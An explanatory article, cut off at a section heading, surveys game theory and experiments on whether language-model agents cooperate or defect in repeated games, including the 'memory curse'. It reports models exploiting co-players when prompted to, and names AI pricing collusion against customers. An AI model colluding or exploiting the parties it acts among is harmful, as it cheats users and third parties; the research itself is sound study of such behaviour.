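# How Interaction History Shapes Whether Learning AI Systems Cooperate or Act Adversarially

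## What a cooperative disposition is and how a history can change it

Interaction history is the past dealings that affect how an agent treats others. The subject now has practical importance for AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions toward a goal with little supervision. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) describes shopping assistants that make purchases for their users and marketplaces where AI agents negotiate for both buyer and seller. Whether such an agent cooperates with the parties it meets or takes advantage of them can depend on what happened in earlier encounters. Research on the question draws on game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It also draws on experiments with reinforcement learners, which improve by trial and reward, and language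 models, which learn first from text.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of the experiments use a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if none cooperates. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working for the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Albert Tucker later added the story of a prosecutor who invites two prisoners, held separately, to confess.

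In the usual version with points, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect, which means taking the action that benefits oneself but harms the other player. The first number in each cell is the player's points, and the second is the co-player's.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

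If the co-player cooperates, a player earns 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the co-player defects, the player earns 1 point by defecting and none by cooperating. Defecting is the better choice in a single round whatever the co-player does, and a player can work this out from its own payoffs alone. The co-player faces the same payoffs, so two players who both reason correctly end up with 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each. Taking turns exploiting each other would earn them an average of 2.5 points each per round, which is less than the 3 they would earn by both cooperating.

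Over many rounds the argument loses its grip, because a defection now can cost the player the other's cooperation later.

### Dispositions as rules

A disposition is an agent's stable tendency to act in certain ways across situations, including how it responds to others' actions. The exact counterpart in game theory is a strategy. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) applies the standard definition to AI agents, in which a strategy is a function *f*: *H* → Δ(*A*), where *H* is the set of all possible histories of joint play, *A* is the set of the agent's actions, and Δ(*A*) is the set of probability distributions over them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a strategy reduces to the probability of cooperating after each history.

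Each round has four possible outcomes, so 4⁴⁰ different histories, about 10²⁴, could precede round 41. Nobody can observe an agent's response to all of them, so *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) treats strategy as unobservable and rarely identifiable from behaviour alone. Researchers estimate it from samples. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the play of four known strategies, then applied the best classifier to the moves of language models. They call the rule behind the moves a "behavioural intention" but deny that the models have genuine intentions. "Disposition" likewise describes a pattern of responses and implies nothing about feelings or motives.

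A simpler method records how often an agent cooperates after each of the four outcomes of the previous round. For some well-known strategies the percentages follow from their definitions:

| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only the co-player defected | Only the agent defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tit-for-tat (copy the co-player's last move) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
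| Grim trigger (after one defection by the co-player, defect forever) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Language models fall between these rows. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic's model cooperated 62.6% of the time after a round in which only the co-player defected. Google's Gemini model cooperated 9–16% of the time after any round with a defection.

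An observer can learn little about a rule from a single choice. Three of the four strategies in the table cooperate in the first round and keep cooperating with a co-player who always cooperates, so their moves are identical. Even the four percentages can mislead, because a rule may also depend on the round number. Affonso had 25 models play ten-round games whose length they knew. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth. An observer who saw only round 5 would have taken both for cooperators. A choice may also have no strategy behind it. Tilli notes in *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that a model that is poor at pursuing goals may cooperate out of incompetence.

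An instructed goal is also different from a disposition. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, gave three models a prompt with the rules of the game, a log of past moves and the same objective, to "get the highest possible number of points in the long run". Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave readily as long as the co-player defected in fewer than 30% of rounds, while Llama 3 was exploitative unless the co-player always cooperated. The goal is part of the situation a disposition responds to, so it has to be held fixed when comparing dispositions.

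A cooperative disposition is also not the same as alignment with human interests. Pricing programs that together keep prices high are cooperating at the customers' expense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) calls such unwanted cooperation between AI systems collusion. Conversely, two agents that are each faithful to their own user can fail to reach a deal that would have served both users. Unconditional cooperation is not ideal either, because a player that always cooperates earns nothing against one that always defects. For this reason, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* separates cooperativeness from altruism that others can exploit.

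### Changed behaviour, unchanged rule

Suppose a tit-for-tat player and its co-player cooperate for nine rounds. In round 10 the co-player defects, so in round 11 the tit-for-tat player defects too. If the co-player cooperates in round 11, the tit-for-tat player will cooperate again in round 12. Its disposition hasn't changed, because its rule specified these responses from the start, but anyone watching only the moves would see a cooperator turn hostile in round 11. A grim-trigger player's disposition would also stay the same after the defection, even though the player would never cooperate again.

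If the rule that defines a disposition can take in everything that has ever happened to an agent, no history can change the disposition, because even an agent that rewrote its own policy after every round would be following one fixed rule. Restricting the rule's input to the visible history, meaning the past rounds that the agent can read when it decides, solves this problem. A disposition has then changed if the same visible history, under the same instructions, now leads to a different probability of cooperating. By this test, the disposition of a tit-for-tat player has not changed, because the player would still cooperate if shown the same nine cooperative rounds again.

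Its defection in round 11 also differs from a defection against someone who has done no harm. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) counts any defection in the round right after an opponent's defection as retaliation. By that measure, an always-defect player retaliates against every defection, although it would have defected anyway. Fontana and colleagues use two scores: "retaliatory" is the share of the co-player's unprovoked defections that the agent answers by defecting, and "troublemaking" is the share of the co-player's cooperative moves that the agent answers by defecting. Tit-for-tat scores 1 on "retaliatory" and 0 on "troublemaking", and always-defect scores 1 on "troublemaking".

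A measure that looks back only one round handles grim trigger poorly, because it doesn't distinguish continued punishment from exploitation. Once the co-player has returned to cooperation, the measure counts each further round of punishment as troublemaking. A history in which the co-player has never defected does separate the two strategies, because the grim-trigger player then cooperates while the exploiter defects.

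### How a history reaches an agent's conduct

Where history can affect an agent depends on how the agent acquired its rule. A reinforcement learner starts with a policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each situation and is often close to random at first. As the learner plays, it receives its payoffs as rewards, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. After many repetitions, the policy settles into one that earns high rewards against the co-players it met. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents* describes the simplest case, in which the co-player's policy stays fixed and training searches for the best response to it. Against an always-defect player, the learner gets 1 point for defecting and none for cooperating, so it learns to defect. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns 3 points a round and steady defection soon earns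 only 1, so a learner that gives weight to later rewards can learn to cooperate. After training ends, some learners keep their policy fixed while others continue learning in use.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train it to predict the next piece across an enormous body of writing, which produces a base model. All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes the answers that the second model scores highly more likely. Reasoning models also learn to write out long reasoning before they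 answer. The weights stay fixed during ordinary use, but a model playing a repeated game can still adapt to earlier rounds, because it receives a log of them as text each time it has to choose. This adaptation is called in-context learning, and it ends when the log is no longer in the input.

A history can affect what an agent does through the record in its input. The record changes what the agent's rule responds to, but not the rule itself. A file of notes that the agent keeps between conversations works the same way, but its effect lasts longer.

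History can also change an agent's weights, if developers train the model on past interactions or if the agent keeps learning while in use. The effect then remains even if every record of those interactions is deleted, and it can change how the agent treats co-players who had no part in them. By the test above, only this route changes the disposition itself.

The remaining way history can affect an agent's behavior is through reputation, which is what others believe about the agent from its past conduct. Reputation affects how others treat the agent, and so the situations it faces. It can also affect the agent's behavior in advance, if the agent expects news of its present conduct to spread. That expectation varies between agents, and Tilli lists it among the properties evaluators should measure.

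### Who or what caused the defection in round 41?

Suppose a language-model agent has played 40 rounds with one co-player. Both cooperated through round 37, then the co-player defected in rounds 38 to 40 while the agent kept cooperating. In round 41, the agent defects. It may be responding to the three defections, or its behavior may have changed because its developer recently fine-tuned it on transcripts of hostile negotiations. The agent's prompt also mentions that the co-player has seen poor ratings of it from earlier partners, so it may be acting as if defecting could not lower the co-player's trust any further.

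A language model's choices vary between attempts, so an investigator samples the round-41 decision 100 times. Suppose the agent defects in 80 of those samples.

To test whether the agent is responding to the record, the investigator replaces it with 40 rounds in which the co-player always cooperated, and keeps the weights and the mention of the ratings the same. If defections drop from 80 to 10, the agent was responding to the record. The replacement has to be as long as the original, or the length of the prompt might explain the difference. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) took this precaution when replacing real rounds with cooperative ones. Changing only round 40 would show whether the agent responds only to the last move.

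Swapping the weights means restoring the original record and having the version of the model from before the fine-tuning make the decision. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) used the same design, with a scripted past and a single choice at round 41, to compare models at different stages of training. If the older version defects only 10 times, the fine-tuning made the difference. This doesn't yet show that the hostile negotiations were responsible, because any further training might have had the same effect. A fairer comparison is with a copy trained for equally long on negotiations that went well.

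*Hiding the reputation.* The investigator keeps the original record and weights but withholds the ratings from the co-player and deletes the mention of them from the prompt. If the agent then defects less, it was responding to what it had read about the co-player's knowledge. If nothing changes, reputation may still be the cause, because the ratings may have led the co-player to defect in rounds 38 to 40. To test this, the investigator has to replay the game from round 1 with the ratings hidden.

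More than one test can come out positive. If replacing the record and swapping the weights each reduced the count from 80 to 10, the high count required both the unforgiving disposition produced by fine-tuning and the three defections in the record. Testing every combination of the two records and the two sets of weights, with ratings shown and hidden, takes eight conditions and would reveal whether the causes work together in this way. If the fine-tuned agent instead defected 80 times even when its record showed only cooperation, that would rule out retaliation, and cleaning up the record would not make the agent safer to deal with.

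## When repeated play makes cooperation worthwhile

Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma can be worthwhile only if the co-player's later moves depend on what the player does now and enough further rounds are likely. Game theorists call this mechanism direct reciprocity, in which one party helps or punishes another because of how the other treated it.

The four payoffs have standard letters: T for defecting against a cooperator (5 points in the usual version), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for cooperating with a defector (0). The continuation probability, δ, is the chance that another round follows the current one. A game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is 2 rounds at δ = 1/2 and 10 at δ = 0.9.

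### How likely the next round has to be

Suppose the co-player plays grim trigger, so that a single defection ends its cooperation for good. A player who always cooperates can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ),

because the chance of reaching each further round shrinks by the factor δ. A player who defects now gets T once. After that the co-player defects forever, the best reply is to defect too, and the player gets P for as long as the game lasts:

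T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the usual payoffs, the threshold for δ is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. A player who defects gains 2 points immediately and loses 2 points in every later round. At δ = 1/2 there is one later round on average, so the gain and loss balance.

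Tit-for-tat needs a higher δ than grim trigger because its punishment stops as soon as the defector returns to cooperation. A player who defects once and then cooperates gains 2 points in the first round. In the next round the co-player retaliates and the player gets 0 points instead of 3, after which both cooperate again. The defection brings no net gain only if 3δ ≥ 2, or in general if δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 with these payoffs. At δ = 0.6, a selfish player would cooperate with grim trigger but would do better against tit-for-tat by defecting every second round.

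Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player could earn more by changing its own strategy alone. Two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2, and two tit-for-tat players when it is at least 2/3. A stricter standard, subgame perfection, requires each strategy to be a best reply after every possible history, including histories the strategies would never produce. Grim trigger meets this standard, but *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) points out that tit-for-tat generally does not. Suppose one tit-for-tat player has just defected once against another. If the other player retaliates, each will alternate between 5 and 0 points indefinitely, whereas forgiving returns both to 3 points a round. Above δ = 2/3 forgiving is worth more, so a player that cares only about points would not retaliate as tit-for-tat requires.

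### Why the theory does not predict cooperation

The folk theorem generalises these results. A player can secure 1 point a round by always defecting. For any pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than this and that some mixture of the four outcomes can produce, there is an equilibrium with those averages if δ is close enough to 1. In one such equilibrium, both players follow a schedule of moves that yields the averages, and if either departs from it, both defect from then on. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) credits Friedman (1971) and Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) with the finding that patient players can sustain cooperation.

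Mutual cooperation, at 3 points each per round, is one of these equilibria. In another, both players cooperate in odd rounds, and the same player defects in every even round while the other cooperates. The defector averages 4 points per round and the other player 1.5. Extortion strategies are designed to produce unequal splits like this one, by making cooperation the co-player's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains.

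Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ, because a player who cooperates with someone who will always defect only loses a point each time. So although selfish players can sustain cooperation once δ reaches 1/2, the theory gives no reason to expect that they will. Which equilibrium two players reach depends on what each expects of the other, and researchers have had to study that by experiment.

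### When the players know the last round

If both players know that round 10 is the last, neither can lose future cooperation by defecting in it, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 9 can then change round 10, so they defect in round 9 too. This reasoning, called backward induction, extends back to the first round. Two players who apply it consistently defect in every round and earn 10 points each, although they could have earned 30 each by cooperating throughout.

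In a 10-round game, defecting in the last round is best whatever the co-player does. Defecting in round 9 is best only if the player expects the co-player to defect in round 10 regardless, and the case for defecting in each earlier round requires further assumptions about what the co-player believes. In practice, people who know which round is last cooperate a good deal early on and stop towards the end, as *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes. The language models in that audit kept cooperating, which is easy to mistake for a failure of backward induction. Their cooperation was compatible with equilibrium play, because the prompts didn't mention that every game ran for 15 rounds.

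### Mistakes and the strategies that survive them

So far the players have carried out their strategies perfectly. If one of them defects by accident or misreads a move, the strategies behave very differently. The last column of the table comes from applying each strategy round by round.

| Strategy | Rule after the first round, in which all five cooperate | What two players with this strategy do after one accidental defection |
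|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until someone defects, then always defect | Defect for the rest of the game |
| Tit-for-tat | Copy the co-player's last move | Take turns defecting until another mistake |
| Generous tit-for-tat | As tit-for-tat, but answer a defection with cooperation some of the time | Take turns defecting until one forgives |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperate if both made the same choice in the last round | Both defect once, then both cooperate |
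| Forgiver | Defect only if the co-player alone defected in the last round | Take turns defecting until another mistake, which restores cooperation |

A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats its move after earning 3 or 5 points and changes it after earning 0 or 1.

If generous tit-for-tat forgives with probability *q*, a player who defects once loses an average of only 3δ(1 − *q*) points in the next round. The strategy can therefore forgive at most a third of defections without making defection worthwhile, even in an endless game. Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift are vulnerable because they return to cooperation after a round of mutual defection. A co-player who always defects gets 5 points, then 1, then 5 again, which averages 3, the same as steady cooperation. But because the 5 comes first, always defecting earns more on average than cooperating if there is any chance that the game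 will end. With the usual payoffs, neither strategy is in equilibrium with itself unless δ = 1.

Strategies can also be compared by whether they are partners or rivals. A *partner* cooperates fully with a copy of itself and forms a Nash equilibrium with that copy. A *rival* never earns less than its co-player, whatever strategy the co-player uses. Always-defect is a rival but not a partner. Grim trigger is a partner when δ ≥ 1/2. In an endless game it is also a rival, because a defector beats it in only one round, which does not affect the average payoff.

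### How people play repeated games

Laboratory experiments implement δ by having a computer decide at random after each round whether the game continues. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), compared such games with fixed-length games that matched their expected number of rounds. People cooperated more when the end was uncertain, so the prospect of further rounds affected cooperation in addition to the length of the game. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* uses the same kind of control for language models.

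*The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) tested these thresholds with 266 New York University students, who each played between 23 and 77 repeated games, with a new random partner for every game. If one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector got 50 points and the cooperator got 12. If both defected, each got 25. If both cooperated, each got 32, 40 or 48, depending on the condition. The formula above gives thresholds of 0.72, 0.4 and 0.08 for these three rewards. δ was either 1/2 or 3/4, so only the combination of 32 points and δ = 1/2 ruled out cooperation between selfish players. In that condition, cooperation fell to low levels as the students gained experience. In the other five, it did not reliably rise, and in some it stayed low.

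A more demanding threshold predicted cooperation somewhat better. Cooperation is *risk dominant* if grim trigger is the best reply to a co-player who is equally likely to play grim trigger or always-defect. This condition includes S, the payoff from cooperating with a defector, which the equilibrium threshold (T − R)/(T − P) leaves out. It holds when δ ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − S), or 0.6 with the usual payoffs. On average, cooperation grew with experience where it was risk dominant, though it declined in several of those sessions.

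Experience turned out to be important in general. For their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. They estimated how often people would cooperate in the opening round of a game at a low and a high δ:

| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|
| First game played | 49% | 62% |
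| Seventh game | 30% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 81% |

Beginners hardly responded to the continuation probability, while people who had played many games responded strongly. Anyone comparing a language model with humans has to choose between these groups, and a model that starts every game without a record of earlier ones is in some respects more like the beginners. Kasberger and colleagues report from the experimental literature that people mostly use always-defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and rarely use win-stay, lose-shift.

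### The strategies of five language models

*Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, January 2026) reports a study that asked models for their strategies directly, whereas most experiments with language models infer a strategy from the moves in a game. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. They labelled the two options L and R, gave the usual payoffs, and told each model that the interaction would last "several rounds" and that the final reward would be the total number of points. They then either announced the first round or reported the outcome of the previous one, and asked for a single letter. This made five possible questions, and they put each one to each model 50 times. The table shows how often the models cooperated.

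| Model | First round | Both cooperated | Only the co-player defected | Only the model defected | Both defected | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
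| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

All five models kept up mutual cooperation, and only Llama ever cooperated right after the co-player alone had defected. The researchers chose settings that make the models' output nearly deterministic, so the counts of 50 and 0 show only that a model responds consistently to one exact prompt, not how it would respond to a slightly different one. The models also saw only one past round, and longer records can change their choices.

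A separate test shows which models cooperated because more rounds would follow. When the prompt described a single encounter with no further interaction, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, and Gemini cooperated 8 times out of 50. Llama cooperated all 50 times, so its cooperation in the repeated game is not evidence that it was considering future rounds.

Pal and colleagues then calculated whether each strategy was in equilibrium with a copy of itself. In an endless game, where the stopping probability (1 − δ) is 0, all five strategies were partners. At a stopping probability of 0.01 (δ = 0.99), only GPT-4o's and Llama's were still equilibria. Both calculations used the same answers from the models and differed only in the assumed length of the game. Claude's and GPT-5's strategies failed because they always cooperated after mutual defection, which lets a defector earn 5 points and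 1 point in alternate rounds. Gemini's failed because it sometimes defected in the first round. Claude's strategy earned 2.98 points a round against Gemini's, while a copy of Gemini's earned 2.96.

How much this matters depends on the other players. About 2% of a million randomly generated strategies did better against Claude's strategy at δ = 0.99 than Claude's did against itself. Claude's strategy came first in 12 of 15 tournaments among the five models' strategies, since the others rarely tried to exploit it. An agent whose co-players search for weaknesses could not count on this.

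### Do the models respond to the length of the game?

In the next experiment, the prompt stated the chance that the interaction would end after each round, with δ at 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. Claude gave the same answers at all four values. As δ fell, the share of random strategies that beat its self-play score rose from 2% to 22%, 50% and then 100%. Llama's answers did not change either, but it was now playing grim trigger, which is an equilibrium at all four values, so it could not have gained by deviating.

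Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative as the expected game grew shorter. Gemini went from nearly always cooperating in the first round to doing so less than half the time. After exploiting the co-player, GPT-5 cooperated 43 times in 50 at δ = 0.99 and 9 times in 50 at δ = 0.5. Both models changed in the direction that theory and human experiments suggest, but neither model's strategy was an equilibrium at any of the four values of δ. GPT-4o moved between grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift without a clear trend. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) found similarly mixed results in a repeated trust game, in which players can also cooperate or betray. Most models scored highest at around δ = 0.925, and longer games helped some and hurt others.

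Increasing the gain from defecting had more effect. Pal and colleagues used a game in which defecting earns a player *x* more points than cooperating, whatever the co-player does, and mutual cooperation earns each player 10 points. The threshold for grim trigger is δ = *x*/10. When *x* rose from 1 to 9, Gemini's first-round cooperation dropped from 46 times in 50 to 5, and GPT-5's cooperation after mutual defection dropped from 49 to 24. Claude played Forgiver throughout.

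The researchers also had the models play real ten-round games, one for each of the 15 possible pairings, including each model with itself. When the models were told that a game would last at least ten rounds, they all cooperated in every round. When they were told that it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in every game it played, while the other four models cooperated throughout. GPT-5 took only the first step of backward induction, and the other models did not take even that one, although defecting in the last round gives a higher payoff whatever the co-player does.

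### An unforgiving model

GPT-4, an older model, looked far less forgiving. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues paired it with a program that defected in round 1 and cooperated in the remaining nine. GPT-4 cooperated in round 1, then defected in every later round. With payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, this earned it 90 points, while continuing to cooperate would have earned 72. But it cooperated throughout with a program that always cooperated, so its play fits grim trigger rather than plain exploitation.

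It is hard to tell from that game whether this is a grudge or good play, because the prompt stated the number of rounds, and permanent defection is the equilibrium when both players know which round is last. Akata and colleagues tried two changes that help distinguish the two. When they told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, which maximised its points. When they told it that the other player could make mistakes, it returned to cooperation after a defection, as people do when they learn that others sometimes err. But GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round or when the probability of another round changed, so it was probably not working out an equilibrium.

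The two studies' results also differ on the effect of mentioning a termination probability. GPT-4 defected in every round as soon as the prompt mentioned one, even a very small one, whereas GPT-4o and the other later models that Pal and colleagues tested kept cooperating under similar prompts. This difference is one reason not to assume that a result from one generation of models holds for the next.

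### What wording does to a strategy

Pal and colleagues repeated their first experiment with one sentence added to the prompt. When told to "exploit the other agent as much as possible", all five models always defected, apart from a few cooperative openings by GPT-5 and Llama. When told to "try to get more points than the other agent", every model did the same except Llama, which played grim trigger. When told to "be a saint", four models cooperated unconditionally and Llama played Forgiver.

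These sentences give the model a new goal, and a model that exploits others on request is following instructions. That is a safety concern, because anyone who writes the prompt can produce an exploiter, but it doesn't show that the model's uninstructed behaviour is unstable. "Maximize your own number of points" is harder to explain this way, because the original prompt already made total points the reward, so the sentence adds emphasis at most. Yet with it, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o went from usually or always cooperating in the first round to never doing so, while GPT-5 and Llama still always cooperated. The change did not serve the stated aim. In a tournament among the five strategies produced by this prompt, Claude's averaged 1.4 points a round, compared with 3.0 in the tournament without the sentence.

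Llama switched to grim trigger even though the only change to its prompt was a line giving the chance that the interaction would end. At 1%, that line describes a very long game, much like the "several rounds" of the original prompt, yet Llama's cooperation after mutual defection fell from 28 times in 50 to none. Wording that draws attention to the future can also support cooperation. In *SODE* (2026), a long-horizon framing kept a reasoning model's cooperation high and steady against a generous co-player, but hardly affected a model tuned to follow instructions.

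A disposition should be stable across situations. If a paraphrase that leaves the game and the goal unchanged is enough to replace one strategy with another, then "GPT-4o plays grim trigger" describes the model's response to one prompt, which is not enough to support a claim about the model in general. The test of a changed disposition still works, because it compares responses to the same history under the same instructions. Claude is the clearest example of this sensitivity to wording. Its strategy barely moved when δ and the payoffs changed, though both should matter to a self-interested player, and it collapsed when a sentence restated its objective, which should have had no effect.

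Across the 15 versions of the experiment without competitive or altruistic sentences, the models nearly always continued mutual cooperation, and four of the five responded to exploitation by defecting. These two responses are better candidates for dispositions than the named strategies, which also depend on how a model acts after mutual defection and after exploiting the other player, where responses were less stable.

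*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes testing whether claims about cooperation hold up under small changes in how the prompt describes the agent, the game and the past rounds. For research on interaction history, the description of past rounds matters most, because the same ten rounds can appear in the prompt as a table or as a story. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) compares these formats, with 30 runs per condition, and measures whether changing the format shifts cooperation more when two models play each other than when one plays a fixed program. When two models play each other, a small shift in one model's early moves becomes part of the record that the other reads.

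## How much of the past an agent can see

A player cannot reward or punish moves it knows nothing about. With no visible history, a repeated prisoner's dilemma is a series of one-off games, but seeing one past round is enough to play tit-for-tat. In theory, seeing more rounds should not reduce cooperation, because a player can ignore them. If two strategies that use only the last two rounds are in equilibrium, they remain so when both players can see 80, because neither player gains by considering older rounds that the other ignores. Yet many language models cooperate less with each other when their prompts include more of the game's history, an effect that Liu and colleagues call the memory curse.

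### Cooperation with 0 to 80 visible rounds

*The Memory Curse* (May 2026) tested seven open-weight models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout-17B, Google's Gemma-3-12B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. Each played copies of itself for up to 500 rounds, with three runs per condition. The prompt gave the rules, the 99% chance of another round and the goal of maximising long-run payoff. It also included a record of the latest rounds, with the number set at 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80. The models reasoned in writing before each move.

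The agents played four games. The prisoner's dilemma pays 300, 200, 100 or 0 points, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation if δ is at least 1/2, far below the stated 0.99. In the public goods game, each of three players keeps a point or puts it into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally among all three. A contributor therefore gets back only half a point for the point it puts in. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, but if the claims differ, the lower claimant gets 2 points more and the other gets 2 points less. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. In the trust game, mutual cooperation pays each player 10 points and mutual defection pays each 4, and one player can get 20 by defecting against a cooperator.

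In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, the model cooperated less when it could see a longer history. The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves in six of the 28.

| Model and game | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 57.6 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
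| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2 | 100.0 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 25.9 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 50.2 | 34.7 | 61.9 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-7B, public goods game | 65.6 | 100.0 | 74.9 | 64.6 | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game | 2.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Even a fairly short history can reduce cooperation. GPT-OSS-20B still cooperated 84.9% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma with three visible rounds, but most of its decline came between three and five. The decline in cooperation also lowered the models' scores. Gemma's average in the trust game fell from 8.59 points a round with two visible rounds to 5.19 with 80.

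Some of the 18 declines were small. Mistral's cooperation in the trust game, for example, fell only from 37.8% with two visible rounds to 34.8% with 80. In 11 of the 18 combinations, cooperation fell by more than half between those two lengths. Liu and colleagues describe the ten combinations outside the 18 as immune, with at least 95% cooperation at every length. That is roughly true from two rounds upwards, although Qwen dipped to 90.2% in the trust game.

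Whether a longer history reduced cooperation depended on the game as well as the model. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma when it could see at least one past round, but it almost stopped cooperating in the trust game when it could see 80. Five of the seven models nearly always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when they could see any past rounds, so a study of that game alone could have missed the effect.

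A proprietary model showed a similar decline in a very different setting. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) had 100 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash move around a plane and play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Each agent's prompt contained randomly drawn personality scores, the neighbours' current moves and up to three past encounters with each neighbour. Cooperation averaged 90% with no past encounters visible, 26% with one and 8% with three. Without the personality scores, cooperation stayed broadly high, so the effect of a longer record depended on what else was in the prompt.

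### How one defection can fill the record

Liu and colleagues suggest that the decline starts with a chance defection. A model's moves vary between attempts, so one of two cooperating copies eventually defects, and the other retaliates. If only two rounds are visible, these defections soon drop out of the prompt. If 80 are visible, they stay for another 80 rounds, along with any further retaliation. In their account, the prompt gradually fills with rounds in which both players defect. Language models tend to continue this pattern because they are trained to predict text, and a single cooperative move is by then only one line among 80.

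The models' written reasoning contains examples of this. In round 3 of a trust game with two visible rounds, Gemma decided to cooperate to break a run of defections. In round 256 of a game with 80 visible rounds, it decided to continue "mirroring" a co-player that kept defecting. In round 500 of a public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning consisted only of the last line of the record, in which all three players had defected, and the model defected again.

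Defecting in round 256 made sense for Gemma, given a co-player that kept defecting. But the co-player was a copy of Gemma with the same record. Each copy could correctly predict that the other would defect, and because both defected in response, the prediction stayed correct.

Past moves can also affect a model's choice in the last round of a game, when that choice can't influence later rounds. *Coopshift* (October 2026), which found that the memory curse grows after post-training, gave models single decisions in a public goods game, either with or without the record of an earlier game. When the prompt described the round as the last, keeping the point always earned more than contributing it, regardless of earlier moves. Showing the record still lowered contributions by an average of 16 percentage points in models after SFT and 12 in models with further post-training. With a 99% chance of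 another round, the reductions were 16 and 22 percentage points. The final-round effects varied greatly between the seven model families, and hiding the record also shortened the prompt, which may account for some of the difference.

### Changing the record without shortening it

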